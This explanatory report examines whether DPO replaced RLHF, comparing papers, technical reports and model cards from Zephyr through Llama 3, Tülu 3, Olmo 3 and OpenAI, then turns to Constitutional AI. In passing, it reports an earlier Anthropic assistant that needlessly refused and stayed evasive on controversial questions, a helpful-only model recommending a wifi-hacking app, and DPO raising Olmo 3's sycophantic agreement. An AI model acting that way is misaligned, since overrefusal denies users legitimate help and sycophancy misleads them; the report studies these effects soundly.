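The dialogue test was the closest to a chatbot and had the weakest comparison. The group tried a publicly available PPO model but found no prompt or temperature at which it beat the untuned 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. Instead, they had a fine-tuned model write 128 responses, picked the one that a reward model scored highest, and treated this as a rough proxy for PPO. DPO did about as well or better. The result is weak evidence of how DPO compares with a well-run PPO chatbot, because the test didn't include one. The group concluded only that DPO performed "similarly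 or better" than existing methods, and left testing it on far larger models to future work.

For several months, few people outside the group had much success with DPO. One obstacle was that the learning rate had to be unusually low, about 0.0000005. In October 2023, a team at the AI company Hugging Face found settings that worked. *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) started from the open model Mistral 7B and used UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 had rated four responses to each of 64,000 prompts. For each prompt, the team took the best-rated response as preferred and a random one of the others as rejected. Training runs typically took two to four hours on 16 GPUs.

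Zephyr, which was trained with DPO, scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, a conversation test that GPT-4 marks out of ten. Llama 2 Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF and which has ten times as many parameters, scored 6.86. The two models also differed in their base model, SFT data and source of preferences, so the scores don't isolate the algorithm's effect, though they made it easy to conclude that DPO had beaten RLHF. Llama 2 Chat was slightly ahead on another chat test, AlpacaEval. Tunstall and colleagues also listed GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and GPT-4 as RLHF models, and all three beat Zephyr on MT-Bench.

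The Zephyr team wrote that their method "requires no human annotation", which was true because GPT-4 had done the judging. The choice of judge is separate from the choice of algorithm. For example, the developers of Xwin-LM, another open model, had combined AI preferences with PPO. Lambert tells his students that methods like DPO need feedback data, "not necessarily human feedback data". Someone who leaves out that distinction can easily misrepresent Zephyr as proof that DPO needs no feedback at all.

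In November 2023, *Camels in a Changing Climate* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2023) showed that DPO also worked on a much larger model, the 70-billion-parameter version of AI2's Tülu 2. The DPO training took about a week. It raised the model's win rate on AlpacaEval from 86.6% to 95.1%, but the model's average over seven tests fell slightly, from 73.8 to 72.1, mainly because its score on a multilingual test dropped from 53.6 to 35.8. Ivison and colleagues described this stage under the heading "RLHF training" and said they chose DPO because it was simple to implement. They evidently saw DPO as a way of doing RLHF, in the loose sense of the term, rather than as a replacement for it.

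### Andrew Ng's letter

In early January 2024, a newsletter by Andrew Ng, founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, brought the word "replaced" to a much larger audience. In the opening letter of *AI Discovers New Antibiotics, OpenAI Revamps Safety, Researchers Define AGI*, Ng wrote that the DPO paper made him feel like giving its authors a standing ovation. He called RLHF "a key building block of the most advanced LLMs" and said the authors "seem to have replaced it with something simpler and more elegant".

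The full letter is careful. Ng warned that it is easy to get excited about research before it has stood the test of time, and said he was "cautiously optimistic" that DPO would have a huge impact over the next few years. The only product he named was Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral. His main point was that universities could still do important work on language models without the computing resources of big companies.

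However, he went beyond the original paper in two ways. He described RLHF as part of the most advanced models and then said that DPO had replaced it, which made a result about small models sound like one about the largest. He also wrote that DPO achieves RLHF's objective better than "most implementations of RLHF itself", but Rafailov and colleagues had compared it with a few versions of PPO, and had measured success on the objective itself only in the film-review task.

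Later articles tended to repeat Ng's praise but leave out his caution. De Gregorio's *DPO, Open-Source’s New Weapon in the AI War*, published on the website Towards AI that same month, opened with the question "The end of RLHF?", followed immediately by Ng's line about the standing ovation. De Gregorio also took Ng's point about universities further, suggesting that DPO could let the open-source community challenge the big tech companies. Ng had not said that RLHF was ending or that DPO would change the balance between open and closed developers.

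A machine-learning journal club in Austin discussed the DPO paper on 25 January, partly because Ng had praised it in a tweet. In a write-up of the meeting, *Direct Preference Optimization*, Aggarwal (2024) introduced DPO as "emerging as a superior method" and said at the top that it performs better than RLHF. Near the end, Aggarwal noted that the paper's authors "were careful in stating that further tests are needed on larger models". Anyone who read only the top of the write-up would miss that caveat.

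Singh's tutorial for the publisher Analytics Vidhya, *What is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)?*, goes further. Singh wrote that RLHF can be "less efficient and stable compared to DPO, especially in large-scale implementations". The original experiments were all small, so they could not support the claim about large-scale use. Singh also wrote that DPO "will instantly change each time you use new data", whereas PPO requires a new reward model. DPO does avoid retraining a reward model, but the developer still has to train the language model on the new pairs. When the tutorial was last updated, in September 2024, there was already published evidence against its claim that DPO performs at least as well as PPO.

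### From "simpler" to "what leading labs use"

By the end of 2025, some vendors were describing DPO as established practice at the top companies. CallSphere's *RLHF Evolution in 2026* (2025, updated June 2026) lists four steps under the sentence "Leading labs now use multi-stage alignment pipelines". The steps are SFT, then DPO or a related method called KTO on human data, then more rounds of DPO on AI-judged data, then periodic updates from user feedback. According to CallSphere, labs increasingly reserve PPO for tasks such as maths and coding, where a computer can check the answer.

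CallSphere cites only three sources, the research papers that introduced or tested DPO, KTO and AI feedback. The papers show that these methods exist, but CallSphere added the claim that leading labs combine them in this order. Some labs may well work like this, but CallSphere names none that follows all of these steps.

Two details suggest that nobody checked CallSphere's page closely. The page dates KTO to late 2024, but the paper it links to came out in February 2024. It also says that Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on AI feedback guided by written principles, produces preference pairs for DPO. Anthropic published that method in 2022, before DPO existed, so the original version cannot have used DPO. Anthropic could have switched to DPO later, but CallSphere gives no evidence of this.

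One vendor that disputes the claim is OpenTrain, which recruits people to evaluate models and label preference data. *Direct Preference Optimization vs PPO after RLHF* begins by stating that DPO "did not replace RLHF in full". It cites public reports from Meta, Alibaba's Qwen team and DeepSeek, and adds that what they describe is "not a universal fact about every closed frontier stack". OpenTrain has a commercial reason to argue that good preference data still matters, but public reports from labs are the kind of evidence that a claim about their methods needs.

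### Doubts from people who used DPO

The slogan spread even though several specialists had publicly questioned it from the start. Lambert is a notable example because he co-wrote the papers on Zephyr and Tülu 2. In early December 2023, a month before Ng's letter, he reviewed the evidence in *Do we need RL for RLHF?*, a post on his blog Interconnects that followed two weeks of argument on Twitter. He concluded that nobody yet knew whether RL was needed, and he expected it to take at least another six months to find out.

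Lambert thought the open models that broke through had used DPO largely by chance. He credited their success to good data and well-chosen settings, and he thought open developers' main problems were data, tools and evaluation rather than the choice of algorithm.

Lambert was just as sceptical of two early results against DPO, neither of which he considered conclusive. The developers of Starling, another open model, had found that DPO gave "no significant improvements over the initial model", while online reinforcement learning helped. But their starting model had already been through a different kind of offline preference training, which may have left DPO little to add. Nvidia had found a slight advantage for PPO, but had used a DPO learning rate 18 times the one that worked for Zephyr.

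Lambert also wrote in the post that the leading labs "clearly" train reward models separately from the policy, "based on many conversations". DPO does not allow this separation. His evidence is second-hand, and he named no lab, model or employee. Still, he had asked people who might know, and their answers contradicted the idea that the labs had moved to DPO.

The following May, Lambert gave a guest lecture in a Stanford course on language processing. He told students that there were "still plenty of models" on which PPO and similar methods did better, although the title of his slides, *Life after DPO* (2024), could suggest that the debate was over. He also showed unfinished results from AI2, which he summarized as "PPO gets the best model, but we don't know why". DPO on an older Anthropic dataset improved a 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model a little, and DPO on UltraFeedback improved it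 more. Using PPO instead of DPO on the same UltraFeedback data produced a still better model.

Lambert also said that DPO had made it much easier to start doing alignment research, but that academics still lacked the resources, particularly human preference data, to do RLHF as companies did. This helps explain why the slogan seemed so plausible. The people writing papers and tutorials were using DPO and could easily assume that the labs were too. Yet Meta had just named both PPO and DPO among the methods it used for Llama 3.

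*RLHF without RL*, a blog post published through the 2024 ICLR machine-learning conference, refers to reinforcement learning's "recent displacement" by DPO, but describes the original DPO experiments as small-scale and "not very convincing". It relies instead on others' later success with DPO, mainly in Zephyr and Tülu 2. Those examples show that DPO was spreading among open models, but they are not evidence about companies that keep their methods private.

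The same post argues that supervised learning can do the job of reinforcement learning in RLHF. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns new facts from its environment. In RLHF, the model generates the responses itself, and the reward model scores them using only what it learned from the original comparisons. No new human information enters during training, so PPO has no source of information that DPO lacks.

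This is right if a developer collects preferences only once. But a developer can collect new comparisons between rounds of training, as OpenAI did to some extent with InstructGPT, and each round adds information about the model's current mistakes. DPO can use new comparisons too, so this favors fresh data rather than PPO specifically. Even with a single round of comparisons, the two methods can produce different models, because in PPO the model generates responses that are not in the dataset and is trained on their scores.

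### A direct test of DPO and PPO

The most detailed early challenge came in April 2024, when Xu, Fu and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and elsewhere, published *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* They began by asking why DPO did best on academic benchmarks when, they said, the most successful products, ChatGPT and Claude, used PPO. Their claim about the products was weakly supported, and for Claude they cited only the chatbot's web address. People on both sides of the debate were making claims about labs without a document that described the training.

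Their own results don't depend on that assumption. They first proved that any policy PPO can find also minimises the DPO loss, but that other policies, some of them bad, minimise it too. Suppose a reference model writes response A half the time, B half the time and C never, and the only comparison in the data prefers A to B. The DPO loss is at its minimum whenever the probability of B is zero, however the remaining probability is divided. A model that writes A 10% of the time and C 90% of the time therefore minimises the loss, though nobody ever judged C. PPO cannot find this policy, because the KL penalty for writing something the reference never writes is infinite.

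Real language models give almost every response some small probability, so the example is more extreme than anything in practice. But Xu and colleagues found a milder version when they trained small networks on eight prompts with eight possible responses each. With DPO, the probability of one response that the data did not cover rose from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO kept such responses unlikely.

Iterative DPO runs in several rounds. In each round, the model writes new responses, a reward model or a set of tests labels them, and DPO trains the model on the labeled responses. This brings back the sampling that ordinary DPO avoids, and usually the reward model as well.

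| Test | Model | SFT only | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, reward-model score | Llama 2 7B | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| Safety, share of safe responses | Llama 2 7B | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Safety test, helpfulness against a baseline model | Llama 2 7B | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | +1.69 |
| Introductory programming problems (APPS) | Code Llama 34B | 38.6% | not tested | 34.2% | 44.4% |
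| Competition programming (CodeContests) | Code Llama 34B | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

On ordinary dialogue, PPO's advantage was modest. In direct comparisons, GPT-4 rated PPO's response better 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, with the rest tied. On the safety test, iterative DPO's responses were as safe as PPO's but much less helpful.

The safety test also shows how much DPO depends on its data. Starting from a model that had been through general-purpose SFT, DPO produced safe responses only 55.4% of the time. An extra round of SFT on safe responses raised this to 71.8%, and removing pairs in which both responses were safe or both were unsafe raised it to 95.8%. PPO reached 99.5% starting from the general-purpose SFT model.

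The largest gaps were in programming, but these tests are a poor guide to RLHF. PPO's reward came from running the code against test cases, with ten points for passing them all and zero otherwise. This is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which involves no human preferences. DPO scored zero in the competition test, but the model had begun to write meaningless snippets, so this looks more like a collapsed training run than a fair measure of the method. PPO did not always help either. With the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama, it scored 29.4% on introductory problems, slightly below the 30.0% for SFT alone.

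PPO's performance depended heavily on its settings. In its basic form, with a batch of 64 examples, PPO reduced the 34-billion-parameter model's score on introductory problems from 38.6% to 18.0%. Normalising the advantages (how much better or worse each response did than expected) brought the score back to 38.1%. A larger batch raised it to 42.3%, and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy raised it to 44.4%. A researcher who tried PPO without these adjustments would reasonably have concluded that it didn't work. This may be why DPO looked so strong in academic comparisons, including the one in which Rafailov and colleagues could not get a public PPO model to beat its untuned base.

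In their conference slides for *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu and colleagues recommend improving DPO with an extra round of SFT on the preferred responses, careful labelling, and repeated rounds with fresh responses. They did not advise people to abandon DPO. For PPO, they recommend batches of at least 512.

### What later comparisons found

Later studies mostly agreed that PPO and other online methods have an advantage, but a small one. In a chapter on DPO and its variants in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert reviews Xu and colleagues' paper and two others, and concludes that DPO methods are "a hair behind" in all of them. One of the other two is the finished version of the AI2 study he had previewed at Stanford. According to OpenTrain's summary of that study, PPO did better in maths and some general settings, but the quality of the preference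 data often mattered more than the algorithm. The third study found that training on the model's own current responses can beat training on a fixed dataset. That suggests some of PPO's advantage comes from being online, and DPO can gain part of it through iteration.

DPO can be worth using despite its small disadvantage. Lambert points out that it lets a team try out new data quickly, and that data usually matters more than the algorithm. A group with a few GPUs and no reinforcement learning experience may well get a better model from DPO, because PPO does better only when someone has tuned it properly.

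A large lab has the resources for the tuning, which weakens the argument that labs must have switched to DPO because it is simpler. In his 2026 course, Lambert asks why DPO seems to come up so rarely at the frontier if it is so simple and so many models have used it well. He suggests that most labs have the engineers to do other things that can produce better models, and calls DPO a path to a good model "but not to the best model". He presents this as a hypothesis, and although it fits the experiments, it is an outsider's inference about what labs do.

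## What technical reports and model cards say about DPO

Lambert had to guess what the large labs do, but several developers have published their post-training recipes in enough detail to check whether DPO replaced RLHF. Meta, for example, documented its methods before and after it adopted DPO.

### Llama 2 and the small part PPO played in it

Zephyr, which was trained with DPO, beat the RLHF model Llama 2 Chat on MT-Bench, and this helped DPO's reputation considerably. *Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta trained Llama 2 Chat, and PPO played a smaller part than you would expect from the comparison with Zephyr.

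Meta began with SFT on 27,540 examples. It then found that the model's own responses were often as good as the ones people had written, so it put more effort into comparisons and collected over 1.4 million. Annotators wrote a prompt, chose between responses from two versions of the model, and marked how strongly they preferred the one they chose. New comparisons came in every week, so Meta could retrain its reward models on the latest model's responses.

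Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, because the two aims can conflict. On Meta's own test, the helpfulness model matched the annotators' choice 63.2% of the time. The rate rose to 80.7% when annotators had called one response significantly better and fell to 54.7% when they saw almost no difference.

Meta used these reward models to train five successive versions of the chat model, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Until V4, it used only rejection sampling, with responses from the 70-billion-parameter model. After V4, it also ran PPO on the rejection-sampled model. Meta trained the smaller Llama 2 Chat models on the responses it had selected from the largest one.

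Meta called the process RLHF and described rejection sampling and PPO as two reinforcement learning algorithms. By this report's definitions, the first four versions were RLHF only in the loose sense. So even before DPO existed, a company could build most of a well-known "RLHF model" without PPO.

### How Meta trained Llama 3

Meta kept most of this process for the next generation. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of post-training, each with the following steps:

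1. Annotators talk to the latest models, compare two responses at each turn and rate how much better one is. They can also edit the better response to improve it further.
2. Meta trains a reward model on all the comparisons collected so far, leaving out pairs in which the two responses were similar in quality.
3. For each prompt, the best current model writes several responses, typically between 10 and 30, and the reward model picks one. This is rejection sampling.
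4. Meta fine-tunes the pretrained model on the selected responses, together with synthetic data for particular skills and a small amount of human-curated data.
5. DPO trains the resulting model on human comparisons, mainly from the newest batches.

The models from one round then helped produce the data for the next. The DPO pairs came from the best models of the previous rounds, so they were closer to what the current model would write than a fixed dataset would have been. The procedure resembles the iterative DPO that Xu and colleagues tested, except that people labelled the pairs.

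Meta set β to 0.1 and made two changes to the DPO loss. First, it left out the special tokens that mark the start and end of a message, after seeing models repeat themselves at the end of a response or stop abruptly. These tokens appear in both the preferred and the rejected response, so the loss pushes their probability both up and down. Second, Meta added an ordinary SFT term on the preferred responses, with a weight of 0.2. This term helps stop the preferred responses from becoming less likely during training, the problem Lambert shows his students.

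Meta also used the reward model to filter data. It treated an example as high quality if its reward score was in the top quarter or if an earlier Llama 3 model gave it the maximum score. The two signals often disagreed, and Meta found that accepting an example on either one identified the most high-quality data.

For coding, Meta also used feedback from running the code, which doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. Training the 405-billion-parameter model on its own solutions without this feedback did not help and could make it worse. Llama 3 wrote solutions and tests, and when something failed, it received the error messages and tried again. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but correct after revision. Meta produced roughly a million coding dialogues this way and used only those that passed every check as SFT data. It did not use the test results as a reward in reinforcement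 learning.

### "Llama 3 used DPO instead of RLHF"

*LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic fields, says that Llama 3 uses DPO, in contrast to "other LLM model families that employ RLHF". It also correctly reports that Meta tried PPO and preferred DPO.

The contrast is accurate for RLHF in the narrow sense, since Meta's final recipe did not use reinforcement learning. But Meta kept much of the rest of the RLHF pipeline, which a reader would probably assume it had dropped. Although DPO's main selling point is that it needs no reward model, Meta trained a new one in every round and used it to choose the SFT data. Meta also kept collecting human comparisons and sampling many responses per prompt. The largest change in method from Llama 2 was that DPO replaced PPO in the final step.

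Meta's own summaries make the mistake easy because they leave out the reward model. The introduction to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* lists SFT, rejection sampling and DPO, and contrasts them with "more complex reinforcement learning algorithms", citing the InstructGPT paper. The overview that follows mentions only SFT and DPO. The reward model first appears as part of the recipe in the chapter on post-training, where Meta calls it and the language model the "backbone" of its strategy.

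The name "Llama 3" also refers to two sets of models. Meta released the first set in April 2024 and listed both PPO and DPO among its methods. The longer report came out in July, and all its results are for the Llama 3.1 models, which it calls "Llama 3" for brevity. Its training recipe applies to the 405-billion-parameter model unless Meta notes otherwise. The two accounts don't necessarily conflict, because Meta may have used PPO for the April models and dropped it by July. The claim that Llama 3 used DPO and not PPO is therefore well supported only for the July models.

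Those models are still the best evidence for the slogan. Meta had the staff and hardware to run PPO, had used it on Llama 2, and reported that DPO "required less compute for large-scale models and performed better", especially at following precise instructions. This also counts against Lambert's suggestion that well-resourced labs would choose something else. However, Meta gave no figures and did not describe how carefully it had tuned PPO, and tuning made a large difference in Xu and colleagues' experiments. Meta also made the comparison in a pipeline that had already used a reward model to select the SFT data, so it doesn't show that DPO is enough on its own.

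Nvidia combined DPO with a reward model more directly. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes a preference stage of DPO followed by three rounds of a new method, reward-aware preference optimization (RPO). Most of the preference pairs were synthetic, and Nvidia used its reward model to choose the better response.

RPO addresses a weakness in DPO, which uses only which response won, not by how much. If the reward model gives one response 4.1 and another 4.0, DPO keeps making the second less likely even though it is almost as good, because the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. Nvidia found that this led to overfitting and caused the model to "unlearn" good responses. RPO instead trains the model toward a margin that matches the difference in reward, so a small difference in quality has a small effect. This requires scores from a separate reward model.

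### Tülu 3 used both DPO and PPO

From late 2024, AI2 used DPO in a different role, as the stage between SFT and reinforcement learning. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes training Meta's Llama 3.1 base models with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). AI2 released the data, code and intermediate models with the report.

The DPO stage used about 354,000 preference pairs. The SFT model and other models wrote the responses, and GPT-4o judged them. The choice of judge made little difference. When the team used five different AI judges on the same 10,000 prompts, the resulting models' average scores ranged from 56.6 to 57.3.

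The team compared several algorithms on an early SFT model that scored 55.7. Standard DPO scored 55.2, and PPO scored 54.5 and 55.5 with two settings, so neither improved on the SFT model. The only method that did was a version of DPO that divides each log-ratio by the length of the response, which keeps long responses from dominating the loss. But its scores ranged from 46.8 to 57.3 depending on the settings, a spread of more than ten points, while the best results for DPO and PPO differed by less than two. If the team had tried only one setting for each algorithm, almost any of them could have come first.

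In a later test, PPO scored slightly lower than DPO and used about 14 times as much machine time (about 28 hours on two machines, compared with about four hours on one for DPO). The team had trained PPO's reward model only once, without tuning it, and wrote that PPO might well do better with more work. They chose DPO because it let them try more datasets with limited resources, and they did not claim that it was the better algorithm.

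AI2 then used PPO for the last stage. The model answered about 30,000 prompts with maths problems or precise instructions, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. A program checked each response and gave a reward of 10 if it was correct and zero otherwise. The objective is the usual RLHF one, with the program in place of the reward model. AI2 also trained a reward model, which it used as the starting point for PPO's value function. So a model that people could describe as "trained with DPO" also went through PPO, and its developers had to build a reward model.

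The averages after each stage show what DPO contributed:

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 72.6 | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| Tülu 3 405B | 77.5 | 79.6 | 80.7 |

DPO accounts for most of the improvement, but the averages understate the effect of RLVR, which targeted only three of the tests. In the largest model, DPO lowered the score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 63.4 to 59.9, and RLVR raised it to 67.3. DPO had its largest effect on AlpacaEval, the chat test, where it raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 12.4 to 33.5. Safety scores fell, going from 93.1 after SFT to 87.2 after DPO and 85.5 after RLVR in the same model.

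AI2 followed the same order for OLMo 2, which it had also pretrained itself. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) later tried to repeat that work and could match AI2's logged DPO run almost setting for setting. But AI2, though a very open developer, had not published the logged settings or the exact code version for its RLVR runs. The names of those runs give learning rates of 0.0000007 and 0.0000009, while the published commands use 0.0000005. Some of the details that determine how well reinforcement learning works are therefore uncertain, although the stages and their order are certain.

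### Why Olmo 3 kept DPO

By 2025, developers of open reasoning models often skipped preference training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) notes that two well-known projects, OpenThoughts3 and s1, used only SFT, while SmolLM3 used SFT and DPO but no reinforcement learning. According to the paper, developers skipped preference training because they saw it mainly as a way to match human values and tastes, which seemed to have little to do with solving maths problems.

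AI2 kept all three stages for Olmo 3 Think, its reasoning model, but used DPO for a different purpose. For each of 200,000 prompts in the preference data, Alibaba's Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters wrote the preferred response, and a version with 0.6 billion parameters wrote the rejected one. The team assumed that the larger model's response was better, without comparing the two. They call this delta learning because it relies on the difference (the delta) between the two responses rather than on how good either one is.

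An experiment on the smaller, 7-billion-parameter Olmo shows why they thought the rejected responses were useful. Their SFT model averaged 70.3 over ten tests. Further SFT on the preferred responses lowered every score and reduced the average to 64.5. When they used DPO on the same responses paired with the weaker model's, the average rose to 72.9. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that the model had already trained on better examples than Qwen's responses, so it had nothing left to gain by imitating them but could still learn from the contrast with a much worse answer.

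They also tested whether DPO was worth keeping when reinforcement learning would follow anyway:

| Training of the 7-billion-parameter model | Average over ten tests |
|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 |
| SFT, then DPO | 72.7 |
| SFT, then RLVR | 71.9 |
| SFT, then DPO, then RLVR | 74.1 |

Reinforcement learning improved the model from either starting point, but the version that had been through DPO finished about two points higher on average. Ettinger and colleagues write that the SFT model never overtook the DPO model after reinforcement learning. In this experiment, however, the SFT model scored higher on two of the ten tests, though by half a point or less, and each result comes from a single run. The average supports their decision to use DPO, but it doesn't show that every reasoning model needs a DPO stage.

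DPO may have helped because it made the model more likely to solve a problem at least once in many attempts. Reinforcement learning can only reward correct answers that the model produces, so it can make a successful approach more common only if the model already solves the problem some of the time.

The last stage used a modified version of GRPO without the KL penalty of the textbook RLHF objective. AI2 calls this stage RLVR, but about a fifth of the prompts were general chat, where a program can't check the answer. An AI judge scored the responses to these prompts, sometimes by comparing them with a reference answer. This part of the training is closer to reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

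Later training can undo some of DPO's effects, so a list of training stages doesn't show how much of the final model's behaviour comes from each one. DPO raised the 32-billion-parameter model's AlpacaEval score from 69.1 to 78.6. Reinforcement learning for 750 steps lowered it to 74.2, and when AI2 continued to 2,300 steps for Olmo 3.1, it fell back to 69.1. Over the same period, the score on IFBench, a difficult instruction-following test, rose from 34.4 to 68.1.

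Some effects of DPO do last. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through RLVR. The preference data included 125,000 delta-learning pairs and 125,000 pairs judged by a GPT model, and training on the delta-learning pairs alone produced more sycophancy than training on the judged pairs alone. This is a drawback of using model size as a proxy for quality, and it comes from the data as much as from DPO.

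AI2 also released Olmo 3 RL-Zero models, which go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, so that researchers could study how pretraining data affects the results. These models also show that RLVR can be done without SFT or DPO. AI2 kept DPO in its main models because they scored better with it.

### What OpenAI discloses

OpenAI publishes much less about its methods. *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch post for its September 2026 model, credits the model to work on "pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". The safety overview attributes the model's better alignment to improvements ranging from the pretraining data to "our grading during reinforcement learning", and the system card repeats that passage.

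These statements are enough to reject the claim that DPO has replaced reinforcement learning at OpenAI. They do not specify the algorithm or what "grading" involves, which could be a reward model trained on human comparisons, an AI judge, a set of tests, or all three. They are also compatible with a DPO stage before reinforcement learning, as in Tülu 3, or with OpenAI using DPO for human preferences and reinforcement learning only for maths and code, which is roughly how CallSphere describes the leading labs.

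OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which European law requires, doesn't show whether OpenAI used DPO either. The seven-page summary lists data sources, including web pages, non-public data from partnerships with third parties, conversations with ChatGPT users who had not opted out, and work commissioned from experienced professionals. OpenAI also used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 to generate synthetic data, whose stated purposes include instruction following, reasoning and safety. All of this could serve as examples to imitate, pairs to compare or prompts for reinforcement learning. The official form covers data sources, and OpenAI completed it without listing any training stages, preference data or algorithms.

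The claim that OpenAI uses PPO has a similar weakness to the claim that it moved to DPO. OpenAI named PPO for InstructGPT and text-davinci-003, but those models date from 2022. Its more recent cards for o3 and GPT-5.4 Thinking mention reinforcement learning only in general terms. OpenAI may still use PPO, but the older documents can't establish that.

OpenAI has also offered DPO to customers who want to fine-tune its models, but this is weak evidence about how it trains its own. A typical customer has a modest set of preference pairs and doesn't want to run a reward model, so DPO suits them well. OpenAI can collect new comparisons whenever it likes and has its own reinforcement learning systems, so its reasons for choosing a method are different.

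### The disclosures side by side

The table covers models from 2023 to 2026, with "reinforcement learning" shortened to "RL".

| Model | Post-training stages, in order | DPO named? | Online RL named? | How exact the disclosure is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat (2023) | SFT; repeated rejection sampling; PPO added after the fourth version | No | Yes, PPO | Algorithms, amounts of data and many settings |
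| Zephyr (2023) | SFT; DPO | Yes | No | Algorithm, dataset and settings |
| Tülu 2 70B (2023) | SFT; DPO | Yes | No | Algorithm, and the reason for choosing it |
| Nemotron-4 340B Instruct (2024) | In the preference stage: DPO; three rounds of RPO | Yes | Not in the preference stage | Algorithms, rounds and source of preferences |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | Six rounds of reward modelling, rejection sampling, SFT and DPO | Yes | PPO tried but not adopted | Algorithms and many settings |
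| Tülu 3 (2024) | SFT; DPO; RLVR | Yes | Yes, PPO | Data, code and settings |
| OLMo 2 (2024) | SFT; DPO; RLVR | Yes | Yes | Code and commands, but no logged RLVR settings |
| SmolLM3 (2025) | SFT; DPO | Yes | No | Stages, as Ettinger and colleagues list them |
| Olmo 3 Think and Instruct (2025) | SFT; DPO; RLVR | Yes | Yes, based on GRPO | Data, code, logs and settings |
| Olmo 3 RL-Zero (2025) | RLVR only | No | Yes, based on GRPO | Data and code |
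| OpenAI o3 (2025) | Not listed | No | Yes, in general terms | Family of methods only |
| OpenAI GPT-5.4 Thinking (2026) | Not listed | No | Yes, in general terms | Family of methods only |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Not listed in the EU summary | Not in the EU summary | Yes, in the launch post and system card | Data sources and a family of methods |

DPO appears in eight of the ten open-weight entries, so it became a standard method among developers who publish their recipes. But AI2 built five of the ten, often with the same people and code, so its three-stage sequence partly reflects one institute's habits. Other researchers now reuse that sequence. For example, *WildTrace* (2026), which tests ways to detect a model's training data, applies SFT, DPO and GRPO to Olmo 3. As more studies do this, the sequence may look like general industry practice even if few companies follow it.

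The slogan is most accurate for Llama 3.1, where Meta tried PPO and chose DPO for the final step. Zephyr, Tülu 2 and SmolLM3 used DPO as their only preference training, but with no sign that it replaced an earlier PPO stage. The slogan is wrong for Tülu 3, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3, which used online reinforcement learning after DPO, and for DeepSeek's R1, which went through two rounds of reinforcement learning.

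Human comparisons have largely disappeared from several of these pipelines. Zephyr and Tülu 3 used GPT models as judges, Nvidia mostly used a reward model to rank synthetic pairs, and Olmo 3 Think picked the preferred response by the size of the model that wrote it. The choice of judge is separate from the choice of algorithm, so DPO did not cause this change. Meta, for example, used DPO with human comparisons for Llama 3.1.

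## The belief that Constitutional AI replaced human feedback at Anthropic

Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in December 2022, originally combined human feedback with feedback from a model that judged responses against a short list of written principles. Many later accounts claim that the method replaced human feedback in Claude's training, but Anthropic still listed human feedback among its methods for a model it released in February 2026.

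### How the 2022 method worked

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful responses. They also wanted to fix a fault in Anthropic's earlier assistant, which often refused controversial questions and could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation. Crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful prompts, so the assistant had learned to give them.

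The team started from a model that Anthropic had trained with RLHF to be helpful, using only human judgements of helpfulness. A model like this tends to go along with harmful requests. In the first phase, it corrected its own answers:

1. The model answers a prompt that someone wrote to provoke a harmful response. In the paper's example, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app for it.
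2. The researchers pick one of 16 principles at random and ask the model to criticise its answer accordingly. The model writes that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal.
3. They ask the model to rewrite the answer. The new version advises against the hacking.
4. They repeat the critique and revision, for four revisions in all, picking a principle at random each time.
5. They fine-tune a pretrained model on the revisions. They also include the helpful model's responses to ordinary prompts, so that the new model stays helpful.

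The critiques mattered less than the method's description suggests. Many were inaccurate or overstated, and large models did almost as well when the researchers skipped the critique and asked directly for a revision. The team kept the critique step because it might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

The second phase was reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The fine-tuned model wrote two responses to each harmful prompt. A separate model then read the conversation, a principle and both responses, and answered a multiple-choice question about which response was better. The team used the probabilities it gave to the two options as labels for training a reward model. If p is the probability that response A is better, and r_A and r_B are the reward model's scores, the standard loss for such labels is:

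−p · log σ( r_A − r_B ) − (1 − p) · log σ( r_B − r_A )

When p is 1, this is the loss OpenAI used for InstructGPT's reward model, and it keeps falling as A's lead grows. When p is 0.8, the loss is lowest at a lead of about 1.4 points, so the reward model learns that A is probably, but not certainly, better. Bai and colleagues found that these graded labels worked much better than all-or-nothing ones. The reinforcement learning that followed was the same as in RLHF.

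### The human comparisons that remained

The AI model compared responses only for harmlessness, while people still compared them for helpfulness. The reward model trained on 182,831 AI comparisons and 135,296 human ones, so about 43% of the comparisons came from people. The helpful model that wrote the first answers, the critiques and the revisions had also been trained with human feedback.

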